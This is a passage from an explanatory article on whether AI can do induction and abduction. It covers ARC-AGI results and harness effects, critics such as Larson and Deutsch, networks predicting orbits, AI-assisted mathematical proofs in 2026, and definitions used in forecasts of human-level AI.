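The questions become harder when categories contain other categories. Most models fell from above 80% accuracy to below 50% when the questions went from one level of categories to two, even though the average number of hypotheses needed rose only from 3.0 to 3.5 and the number of background facts from 9 to 14. The strongest models, GPT-5.4 and o3, often explained nearly all the observations in the shallower category trees but found the simplest explanation noticeably less often. Models reversed rules, for example turning "all cats are mammals" into "all mammals are cats". They also added a rule for a subcategory when a rule for the whole category already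 covered it.

Eight worked examples in the prompt improved results on the deepest trees when the examples were equally deep, but single-level examples made little difference. This fits the account of in-context learning in which a prompt shifts weight towards tasks like the ones it contains. The newest model in the study, GPT-5.4, is several releases old. It was among the models that scored under 1% on the newest ARC-AGI games in March 2026, and its successors have since solved nearly all of those games. Those successors may not make the same mistakes on Sun and Saparov's questions, but doing well at games doesn't guarantee that they prefer simple explanations.

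### Learning how sure to be

The tasks in both of these studies have a definite right answer. In everyday induction, the evidence often leaves several answers open, and the reasoner has to judge how likely each one is. Zhang and colleagues designed their training with probabilistic programs to teach models to make such judgments, using situations from sport, healthcare and general life.

The training brought the answers of a small model, Llama-3-8B, closer to people's on sports situations with an unfamiliar structure. R², a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect, rose from 0.509 to 0.775. Explicit programs from an earlier system reached 0.769, so the network had learned to do in one pass roughly what those programs calculate. A version trained only on sport also improved on healthcare questions. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, accuracy rose only from 60.0% to 61.2%, but the average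 gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy fell from 28 percentage points to 11.

More surprisingly, Gemini 3.1 Pro was further from the calculated answers than Llama-3-8B, a far weaker model, had been even before its training. That suggests skill at mathematics and coding doesn't automatically produce good judgement about uncertain evidence. But a language model wrote the programs that calculated the answers, and Gemini may sometimes have made different but equally reasonable assumptions, for example about how much luck affects a match. Google has since replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 4, and the two models that Zhang and colleagues trained were already old in 2026.

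### Chollet's measure of intelligence and the first puzzles

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, rather than by how well it performs any particular one. Suppose two people become equally good at a card game, but one needed three hands to learn it and the other needed three thousand. They would score the same on a test of skill, but the quick learner would score higher on Chollet's measure. Likewise, a program that plays Go brilliantly after millions of practice games has shown great skill but not necessarily much intelligence. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

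Chollet published a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, along with the proposal. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the format. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, up to 30 cells by 30, in which the second grid results from applying a hidden rule to the first. The solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. The puzzles require no language or school knowledge, only basic ideas such as objects and simple geometry. A very small puzzle of this type, with grids of just one row, might be:

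| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | blue, blank, blank, blank | blue, blue, blue, blue |
| Example 2 | blank, red, blank, blank | blank, red, red, red |
| Test | blank, blank, green, blank | ? |

The first example fits the rule "fill the whole row", but the second doesn't. Both fit the rule that colours spread to the right, which would make the answer blank, blank, green, green. They also fit "blue fills four cells and red fills three", which gives no answer for green. Nearly everyone would ignore that rule, so even this puzzle depends on the solver having a sensible inductive bias.

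In the first public competition, in 2020, the winning program solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by searching through combinations of operations that people had written for them. This was an early use of program synthesis on the benchmark, and the approach dominated for three more years. In June 2024, Ryan Greenblatt reached 43% by having a language model write and refine thousands of candidate programs for each puzzle, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. Test-time training, in which a model trains briefly on the puzzle it is trying to solve, reached 53.5% in that year's competition.

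That December, OpenAI's o3 scored nearly 76% with modest computing and passed the benchmark's human baseline of 85% with much more, according to Data Phoenix's *The newly released ARC-AGI-2 brings new challenges for reasoning models*. Language models that answered without extra work on each puzzle still did poorly in March 2026. Training on more text had not been enough, and progress came from methods that let a model search or adapt while working on a puzzle.

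ARC Prize released a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. Its puzzles combine several rules or require the solver to work out what a symbol stands for. They take people about 300 seconds on average, compared with 30 for the earlier set. eWeek's *New AI Benchmark ARC-AGI-2 'Significantly Raises the Bar for AI'* gives launch scores of 0.0% for Claude 3.7 and 1.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

The winner of the 2025 competition scored 24% using a small model. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) calls the refinement loop, which repeatedly revises a candidate solution to one puzzle, the defining theme of that year. ARC Prize reported that, outside the competition, a system using such a loop with Gemini 3 Pro reached 54% at $30 a puzzle, while the best commercial model on its own reached 37.6% at $2.20.

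By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had scored 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 and 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1. Four teams passed the 85% threshold for the grand prize in the 2026 ARC Prize competition, whose results were published on December 4. The winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25% using open-source AI without an internet connection, according to FinanzNachrichten's *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) still lists finding rules from a few examples among the weaknesses of even advanced models. It cites studies from 2023 to 2025, and the newer scores make that conclusion out of date, at least for puzzles of this type.

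However, some of the improvement may come from familiarity with the format. Language models receive the puzzles as grids of digits, and ARC Prize's prompt includes neither the benchmark's name nor the colour each digit stands for. But in its reasoning, Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly called 3 green and 6 magenta, so it had evidently been trained on plenty of ARC-AGI data. A developer could go further by having a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them and train on the solutions that pass a check. The model would then have very good expectations about the kinds of rules puzzle-makers favour. It would still infer each new rule from examples, but its score would be weaker evidence of how well it handles less familiar kinds of problems.

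### Games with hidden rules

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small video games and gives the player no instructions. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell. One game resembles a maze with guards and moving patrols. The player has to find out what the keys do, which objects are dangerous and what counts as winning. This tests the third grade of induction, in which the learner chooses its own experiments, because the evidence depends on the actions the player tries.

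The designers tried to prevent shortcuts. An easy first level introduces each game, and later levels combine what the player has learned. Each level had to be hard enough that random play would win it less than once in 10,000 attempts. The designers judged two games too similar if one program could solve both and was no more than half as long as two separate programs combined. This test applies the idea behind minimum description length to games. Of the 135 games, 25 are public, and the hidden ones are harder and work differently from the public ones.

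ARC Prize paid 486 members of the public to try 414 candidate games at a testing centre in San Francisco. A game could enter the benchmark only if at least two of the ten people who tried it finished every level on their first attempt. The often-repeated statement that humans can solve 100% of the benchmark's games therefore means that some ordinary people solved each game, not that a typical person would solve them all.

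The score depends on the number of actions a player takes, compared with a human baseline. For each level that an AI completes,

level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

An AI that needs twice as many actions as the baseline on a level scores 25% for that level, and one that needs ten times as many would score 1%. Thinking time doesn't affect the score. Later levels count for more: in a game with five levels, the first is worth one fifteenth of the total and the last a third, so an AI that matches the baseline on the first three and then gets stuck scores 40% for the game. ARC Prize stops a run once the AI has used five times the human number of actions on a level. A win on the first level that used nearly all of those actions would therefore be worth about 0.3% of the game.

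The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported at the benchmark's launch that every leading model scored below 1%. A revision of the scoring rule in April changed the figures slightly, to 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.2% for GPT-5.4, both still below 1%. Models passed 1% within months. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 1.5%, and GPT-5.6 jumped to 7.8%. In *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, Alberto noted that models would master the benchmark by the end of the year if that jump continued as a trend.

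They did, at least under one way of running the test. The table's July scores come from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* and *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. The September scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the December scores come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

| Date (2026) | Model | Standard harness | With the provider's memory features |
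|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | not reported |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own run) |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | not reported |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not reported |

With its memory features on, GPT-6 Astra also needed less experience than people did, using fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected AI to continue to trail humans in action efficiency, because even a model that could solve a game would need far more exploration. But once leading models had understood a game's rules, they usually played about as efficiently as a person.

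In its notes, Astra invented a compact shorthand for each game, recording where objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make in what order. In a separate test that let it run code, it wrote small programs to simulate the game. For the maze with guards, it began with a program for finding a route, added rules for combat and then for patrols, and used another program to check its predictions against what happened. This is recognisably a cycle of forming, testing and revising hypotheses. The human testers had no such tools, so the results with code can't be fairly compared with theirs.

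### How much depends on the harness

The same model could score 62.7% or 99.9% depending on its harness, the software around it. A model playing a game receives a new request at every turn. ARC Prize's standard harness discards the model's private reasoning after each action, so the model can carry forward only the notes it has written down. OpenAI's features keep that reasoning from one request to the next and condense older parts of the conversation when it grows too long.

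The detailed results suggest that memory was the main obstacle. With OpenAI's features, Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% however much reasoning ARC Prize allowed it. In the standard harness, it scored 62.7% with the maximum amount of reasoning, 17.5% with a little and 35.2% with none. A little reasoning may have been worse than none because a model with no private reasoning does its thinking in visible notes, which the harness keeps, while a model with a little does some of its thinking in private reasoning, which the harness deletes.

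Which score is fairer depends on what the test is for. ARC Prize originally counted only results from its standard set-up, because a harness can contain much of the solution. In an early experiment, researchers built a harness after studying three of the public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game, but on a further one the model scored 0% with or without it. The harness contained people's ideas about how to play, which helped only where they suited the game. To show how much a harness can contribute, ARC Prize released one that gets a perfect score on the public games by replaying human moves.

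OpenAI's features, by contrast, are general tools that any customer can use for any task. The Decoder reported that Chollet accepted this distinction after OpenAI complained about GPT-5.6's low score. He ruled out harnesses that were built for the benchmark or contained knowledge of its format, but allowed general settings if testers reported them and their cost. ARC Prize now publishes both scores.

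The higher score seems more relevant to whether a machine can find rules by experiment, because human testers also remembered their earlier thinking and did not have to start each turn from written notes. The standard score is better for comparing companies' models under identical conditions, and it shows that some models are still poor at deciding what to write down. The ranking can also change with the harness. Claude Fable 5.2 leads in the standard harness, while GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100% in either.

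Some of the best harnesses on ARC Prize's community leaderboard make the model state its hypotheses. One of them, Retrodict, doesn't let the model take another action until its proposed rule reproduces everything it has seen. Retrodict's author reports a score of 99.9% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. In the 2026 competition, where systems had to play hidden games offline, the best system scored 72.56%. No one has claimed the competition's grand prize for ARC-AGI-3.

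### Cost, practice and closed worlds

Astra was efficient in its actions but cost more than paying people to solve the same games. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the set's 55 games. Human testers earned about $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 for each one they finished. Even if only one attempt in five succeeded, the lowest rate the designers accepted, a complete human solution would cost about $70 per game, so Astra was at least four times as expensive. ARC Prize adds that electricity equivalent to the energy a person's brain uses on one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent, though this excludes the person's pay.

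These costs may fall quickly. Retrodict's run on the 25 public games cost $654, about $26 a game, although those games are easier and its author could study them in advance. Cost also matters for Chollet's definition, but ARC-AGI-3 measures efficiency only in actions, so a model that thinks for hours before each move can get the same score as one that finds the answer immediately. Astra was no cheaper than people, although it learned from less experience.

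The models may also have had practice with games like these, since companies developed Claude Opus 5 and its successors after the format became public. In July The Decoder compared Opus 5's results on ARC-AGI-3 with its results on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. On Witness, Opus 5 roughly tied with two rival models and improved on Opus 4.8 much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making its first move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

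Ning thinks this pattern fits training on the genre, though Witness can't show what data Anthropic used. The same doubt applies to Astra, which also came out after the format was public. But practice probably isn't the whole explanation. The hidden games differ from the public ones, so a player who had learned only the general style would still have to find each game's rules. People also bring years of experience with games and physical objects to the testing centre. Both the people and the models being compared therefore have a lot of relevant background, and it isn't known how much of the models' background came from deliberate preparation.

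The games are also much simpler and more predictable than most of the world. They are deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same result. If a key doesn't open a door, the player can eliminate a hypothesis for good. A doctor whose patient recovers after taking a drug can't be nearly so sure that the drug worked. A perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 therefore doesn't show how well models handle the kind of noisy evidence that Zhang and colleagues studied. Each game also has a fixed goal, a handful of possible actions and rules designed to be discoverable within about 20 minutes.

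ARC Prize said at the launch that mastering the benchmark would not prove that a system was AGI. In September, it called Astra's result a major milestone but wrote that it was "not claiming that it is AGI". That seems fair. The games show that a machine can find unfamiliar rules by experiment, in fewer trials than a typical person, in small worlds where every question has a definite answer. ARC Prize plans to release a successor, ARC-AGI-4, in the first quarter of 2027. According to Faisal, it will concentrate on tasks that require new ideas.

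## Whether machines can form new explanations

Anyone playing an ARC-AGI-3 game can be sure that it has rules and that an ordinary person could find them in about 20 minutes. The astronomers who first noticed Uranus straying from its predicted orbit had no such assurance. They had to think of the possible causes themselves, such as an unseen planet, a flaw in Newton's theory or a mistake in the old records. Several critics of AI have argued that current methods will never lead to machines that can come up with explanations in this way. Most of their arguments predate 2026, when AI began to solve famous problems in mathematics, so there is now much better evidence to check them against.

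### Larson's argument from abduction

The computer scientist Erik Larson made one version of the case in his 2021 book *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence*. A review from the Independent Institute reduces his argument to two premises: that human-level intelligence needs abduction, and that nobody knows how to program abduction. Larson concludes that computers don't have human-level intelligence.

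The Next Web's *Common sense is a huge blind spot for AI developers* (2021) illustrates the first premise with a wet street. A person leaving home sees the street and guesses that it has rained, but then notices that the sun is out and the pavement is dry. They see a street-washing tanker parked nearby and guess that it wet the street. Countless things could have done so, but the person needed only two guesses. For the second premise, Larson argues that machine learning is induction, so its conclusions must in some sense already be in the data, while older rule-based AI is deduction. He adds that the three kinds of inference are "formally distinct", so combining two of them can't produce the third. He doesn't think abduction is beyond machines in principle. In Farsight's *Is Artificial Intelligence a Myth?*, he said that since nature has developed general intelligence, people should eventually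 be able to develop it too.

The first premise seems right, but the second doesn't support the conclusion. Developers choose a language model's training method and find out afterwards what the model can do, rather than programming its abilities directly, so the lack of a theory of abduction doesn't show that trained models can't do it. The distinction between abduction and induction doesn't show this either. Deduction is just as distinct from induction, yet models that learned by predicting text now write long proofs in which every step follows.

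Larson also told Farsight that induction can't handle novelty, because it relies on past observations. His interviewer suggested that a chess master would adapt quickly to shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, while a chess program would have to learn it from scratch. Larson replied that people learn very differently, since chess masters don't play a million games first. The contrast was fair for chess programs, but the best language models now learn unfamiliar games in fewer actions than the median person.

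Some of the disagreement arises because "abduction" covers two abilities. Abe, Ando and colleagues (2026), in *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models*, distinguish choosing the best of several hypotheses from generating one. They quote Peirce's formula, which in outline is:

- Someone observes a surprising fact, C.
- If A were true, C would be a matter of course.
- So there is reason to suspect that A is true.

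The formula explains why A is worth suspecting but not how anyone thought of it, since A already appears in its second line. Critics of AI are mostly thinking of how hypotheses are generated.

Even generating explanations may be fairly ordinary. In PEIRCE-L's *AI and abduction*, an online discussion among readers of Peirce, one contributor says that when his wife is late, he supposes she may still be at work or may have met a friend in the street. He thinks that machine learning makes guesses like these all the time. In his view, language models lacked any way to test their guesses or to indicate which of their claims were guesses.

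### Deutsch's argument from conjecture and criticism

The physicist David Deutsch has a more radical objection, which he takes from the philosopher Karl Popper. Popper held that nobody has ever obtained a scientific theory by induction, because theories are bold guesses that evidence can test but never supply.

In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch (2019) applies the idea to AI. Most guesses are wrong, so any thinker needs a way to correct them. Bayesian updating can adjust the credibility of existing hypotheses or choose among them, but it can't produce new ones. Those come only from creative guessing, which criticism then improves.

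He is right about updating alone. Tenenbaum's model of the number game could never have found a rule that wasn't on its list. But updating can be combined with a source of hypotheses. Solomonoff's scheme starts with every computable hypothesis on the list, which turns invention into a search problem, and a language model can propose hypotheses for a program to test. Squishy Computer's *LLMs for theory-building* describes models that attack a mathematical problem by making many guesses and checking each one. It calls this brute-forcing abduction, though a follower of Popper could reasonably call it conjecture and criticism.

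Language models are also a problem for the claim that induction never produces knowledge. Pietsch argues in *Nothing New Under the Sun* that they infer general relationships from an enormous number of particular examples, without any hypotheses about language itself. A Popperian could reply that training is trial and error rather than induction, since it repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce errors. If so, the dispute is largely about what to call the process, and it gives no reason to expect machines to fail.

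Deutsch's other claim, that thinking has no fixed objective, is harder to answer. He agrees that thinking is a search through a space of ideas, but he argues that people invent and revise their objectives as they go. A chess program has to try to win, whereas a person may prefer the most interesting continuation or invent a different game. He concluded that developers would have to stop using testable objectives to train programs. They have kept using them, and this training has led to major discoveries, but people have still chosen most of the problems. In The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, Deutsch accepts a test proposed by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Deutsch would be convinced by a model that solved quantum gravity and could explain why it chose that problem and how it reached the solution.

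### Predicting orbits without finding gravity

In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that also applies to falling objects and tides. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a neural network that learns to predict orbits also learns the force that explains them.

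They trained a network with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions were nearly perfect, even for systems it hadn't seen. They then trained it further on examples of the gravitational force on a planet and asked it to estimate the force elsewhere. Finally, they used software to search for the formula that best described its estimates. Newton's law is

force ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

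where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The software found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance at all. When the researchers gave a simple predictor the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered Newton's law all five times, so the task was feasible.

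Networks trained on the board game Othello behaved similarly. Their moves were almost always legal, but when Vafa and colleagues trained one to reconstruct the board, it often produced a wrong board that allowed exactly the same moves as the real one. It had kept the information needed to predict the next move and lost much of the rest.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure with orbits to the design of the network. Vafa's network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 labels, and at the start of training it had no information about which labels stood for neighbouring places. Liu and colleagues used the coordinates themselves, and added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up until the predicted planet fell into the sun. Their network then predicted orbits well, but by a version of Kepler's method. Given 100 past positions,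 its internal activity encoded the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly and the force less well. Given only the last two, it encoded the force almost perfectly instead.

Two positions are enough because, over a short time Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and gravity supplies the acceleration. A network given 100 positions can extend the curve, but one given only two has to work out the acceleration.

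The result shows that an ordinary network can represent gravity, so Vafa's negative finding isn't a general limit. But Liu and colleagues chose two positions because they already knew Newton's mechanics, and they knew which quantity to look for inside the network. Every sun in their simulations also had the same mass, so the network never had to learn how force depends on mass. Most importantly, the network that fitted ellipses predicted more accurately, so anyone who selected networks purely for accuracy on familiar orbits would have kept Kepler's method and discarded Newton's. This is the best evidence for the sceptics, since it shows why good prediction need not lead to a deeper explanation.

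However, these networks had trained only on orbits. Vafa and colleagues also gave three general models, including o3, ten force values from each of five solar systems without saying what the numbers represented. The models mostly estimated the remaining values badly, although their training data surely included Newton's law. That test was small, and companies have since released several generations of stronger models.

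### What AI proved in 2026

Mathematics has provided a much harder test. In 2025, researchers tried an AI system called AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), it slightly improved on the best known result for 23 of them and matched it for 36. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* describes the rapid progress that followed. On May 20, 2026, OpenAI announced that a language model had settled a well-known conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points in a plane. In September, amid a dispute with two mathematicians working on a rival proof, the company solved the Navier–Stokes problem of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. In October it released 706 more results at once.

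*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams, October 5, 2026) refutes two standard assumptions of computer science. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified and strengthened. The 3SUM problem is to find three numbers in a list that add up to zero. The number of steps in a well-known method grows with the square of the list's length, and researchers had assumed that no method could get the exponent below 2. The new method lowers it to 1.9992. For all-pairs shortest paths, the problem of finding the shortest route between every two points in a network, the exponent falls from 3 to 2.9995. The result matters because it disproves these assumptions, since even without overheads the 3SUM method would save only about 1% of the steps on a list of a million numbers.

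The Riemann hypothesis followed on November 20. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns the points where a certain function equals zero. Those points help mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. In August, an Anthropic employee had asked Claude to attempt it. The attempt failed, but Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that Claude used earlier human research to raise the share of those points known to obey the hypothesis from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%.

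Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, then proved the full hypothesis with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can understand why*, Alpöge chose the approach and steered Claude towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude supplied key steps, and Alpöge admitted he was not yet an expert in the parts it had worked out.

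On December 2, Google DeepMind announced a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions from the 1980s about the statistics of class groups. Class groups measure how far unique factorisation into primes fails in larger systems of numbers. According to Radar Digital's *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026), the mathematician Carlo Pagano guided a team of AI agents, and a computer checked the main theorems.

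### Whether finding proofs is induction

A finished proof is deductive because each step follows from earlier ones. For decades, computers had checked enormous numbers of cases of the Riemann hypothesis without finding an exception. Mathematicians didn't count this inductive evidence as proof, because the next case might have been an exception.

Finding a proof requires guessing, because there are far too many possible steps to try them all. A mathematician or a model has to guess which intermediate result would help before proving it. These guesses draw on experience with other proofs, which is induction. The reasoning "if this were true, the theorem would follow" also resembles Peirce's formula for abduction, although the intermediate result may not explain anything. The proofs of 2026 are therefore good evidence that machines can guess well in a subject where checking is unusually reliable.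 Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow, so thousands of bad attempts use only computing time.

Peirce defined abduction as "the process of forming an explanatory hypothesis", which doesn't specify a method, but some people would deny that a guess counts as abduction if a machine found it by trying thousands. A program that printed every possible sentence would eventually print the right explanation, and nobody would credit it with insight. A better measure seems to be how many guesses a system needs compared with the number of possibilities. Suppose an explanation takes 100 bits to state, so there are 2^100 candidates of that length. A system that finds the right one within 1,000 guesses, or about 2^10, has in effect got 90 of the 100 bits by favoring plausible candidates and only 10 by testing them. On this measure, brute force and insight differ by degree, and a system can make many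 wrong guesses and still be very good at abduction.

### Explanations that need experiments

In *What The AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Means for Science*, the blogger and neuroscientist Neuroskeptic (2026) asks what the proof means for people who work with experiments and data. Experimental science has nothing like Lean. A test can take months, and a negative result may mean the hypothesis is wrong or only that something went wrong in the laboratory.

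The evidence here is much thinner than in mathematics. One of the clearer cases is Robin, a system of AI agents (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025). It proposed treating dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness, by helping certain cells in the eye clear away debris. People tested its suggested drugs on cells, and Robin analysed the results and proposed further candidates. One was ripasudil, which doctors already used for another eye disease. Robin then proposed an experiment to find out how the drug worked, and the results pointed to a protein that pumps fats out of cells.

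This was a full cycle of proposing, testing and explaining, although people did the laboratory work and an effect on cells doesn't show that the drug would help patients. The drug and the protein were already known, but an explanation can be new even if its parts are familiar, just as Neptune was a new explanation when Adams and Leverrier proposed it, although planets were familiar. A stricter standard would require a new concept, such as Newton's gravity. It will be hard to judge soon afterwards whether a machine has met that standard. In *Grant Sanderson*, Patel and the mathematics educator Grant Sanderson discuss how it can take a century to find out whether a conceptual breakthrough was worthwhile.

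### Solving problems and understanding them

On September 11, 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, objected to AI companies using famous problems as benchmarks. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Terence Tao and colleagues accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but wrote that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. Solving a problem used to bring understanding, because nobody could check a proof without following its reasoning. Lean can now check a proof that nobody has followed. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version of the Riemann proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". The mathematician Maksym Radziwiłł complained that the proof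 doesn't answer the question "why?"

De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and argue that a proof must by definition give people insight. Their argument matters for explanation because mathematicians have so far learned nothing from the proof except that Riemann was right. It doesn't affect whether the hypothesis is true, or whether mathematicians can now rely on the many results that assumed it.

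Another common objection is that no AI has come up with a question as good as Riemann's. In *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, Häggström (2026) reports hearing this from a colleague within a week of the proof and calls it moving the goalposts. He has a point, since hardly any mathematician has posed such a question either. But the charge would be unfair to Deutsch, who had already made the choice of objectives central to his account in 2019.

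Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* reports the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating's views on whether the Riemann proof contains new ideas, which is a separate question from whether anyone understands it yet. In October, OpenAI had proved a weaker statement called the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, and Keating found that its proof used many ideas that people had already toyed with but never put together. His first impression was that the Riemann proof was completely different. If that impression holds up, mathematicians will still have to work out which of the new ideas came from Claude and which from Alpöge.

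## When researchers and forecasters expect human-level AI

In late November 2026, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, raised his estimate of the chance of AGI before 2028 from 50% to 65%. According to Inc. Russia, he did so amid a series of scientific results that included the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Half a year earlier, a large panel of experts had given a median date of 2050. Legg and the panel probably disagree about how fast AI is improving, but they were also answering different questions. "Human-level AI" can mean a program that replaces AI researchers, or machines that can do every job, including those of surgeons and electricians. In one survey, two seemingly equivalent questions produced dates 69 years apart.

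### What counts as human level

Most forecasts with a written definition come from four organisations. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, surveys people who publish at the main AI conferences. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The panel includes computer scientists, economists, people from industry and "superforecasters", who have unusually good records of predicting world events. Metaculus is a website where anyone can make forecasts. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, mostly forecasts what AI will be able to do inside AI companies.

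| Milestone | Used by | What AI must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | AI Futures Project | Code so well that an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | AI Futures Project | Do research so well that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI Futures Project | Beat top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
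| Weakly general AI | Metaculus | Pass several tests that a typical college graduate could pass, using a single system |
| General AI | Metaculus | Pass harder tests, including a physical one |
| AGI | LEAP | Beat a top-tenth professional at 90% or more of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost of human labour |
| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | AI Impacts | Do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, without help |
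| Full automation of labour | AI Impacts | Do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers, without help |

AC and SAR could come well before the rest. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that AI research is mostly digital and has many clear measures of success, and that AI companies have the data and a strong motive to automate it.

The later milestones depend heavily on robots and on cost. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers, when asked about particular tasks, gave even odds that a machine could install the wiring in a new home within 17 years. An AI could therefore beat every top expert at desk work while HLMI was still many years off. An AI that did all desk work brilliantly at twice the price of a human worker could meet LEAP's definition but would fail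 the HLMI test on cost alone.

Metaculus's definitions consist of specific tests. According to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, the weaker question requires one system that can do the mathematics section of a US college entrance exam from a picture, explore all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge, and explain its own workings. The harder question adds, among other things, a robot that can assemble a complicated model car from written instructions. Specific tests make a forecast easier to score, but a system might pass them all and be unable to hold down a job, or prove famous theorems and not qualify because nobody has tested it on Montezuma's Revenge.

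Some forecasts don't define what they predict. The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026* ends its list of predictions with "AGI 2027", and Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, asks how anyone will score it. The lack of a definition is already a practical problem. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, its president, Greg Brockman, hinted that the model might mark the start of the AGI era, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*. ARC Prize had tested the same model and declined to call it AGI.

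### The surveys of AI researchers

In October 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues in the previous year. Only part of the sample received the question about HLMI, and the result is based on 1,714 answers. Respondents had to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption" and to consider feasibility, not adoption. Each person gave three estimates, such as a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 60. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's estimates and averaged the curves. The average curve gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

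An average of this kind can differ from the median researcher's date. If half the respondents gave HLMI a 90% chance by 2047 and the other half gave it 10%, the average would be 50% even though no respondent gave that answer.

Another 774 respondents answered a question about full automation of labour. Their average forecast put the chance of it at 10% by 2037 and 50% by 2116. Taken literally, this result and the HLMI result can't both be right. A job is made up of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every job too. Full automation should therefore come no later than HLMI, but its 50% date is 69 years later.

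Grace and colleagues don't know the reason for the gap, but they suggest several. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that nothing would seriously disrupt science. Before answering, people who got the question about jobs had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. They may also have thought more about physical work, or about when employers would adopt the machines, although the question told them not to consider adoption.

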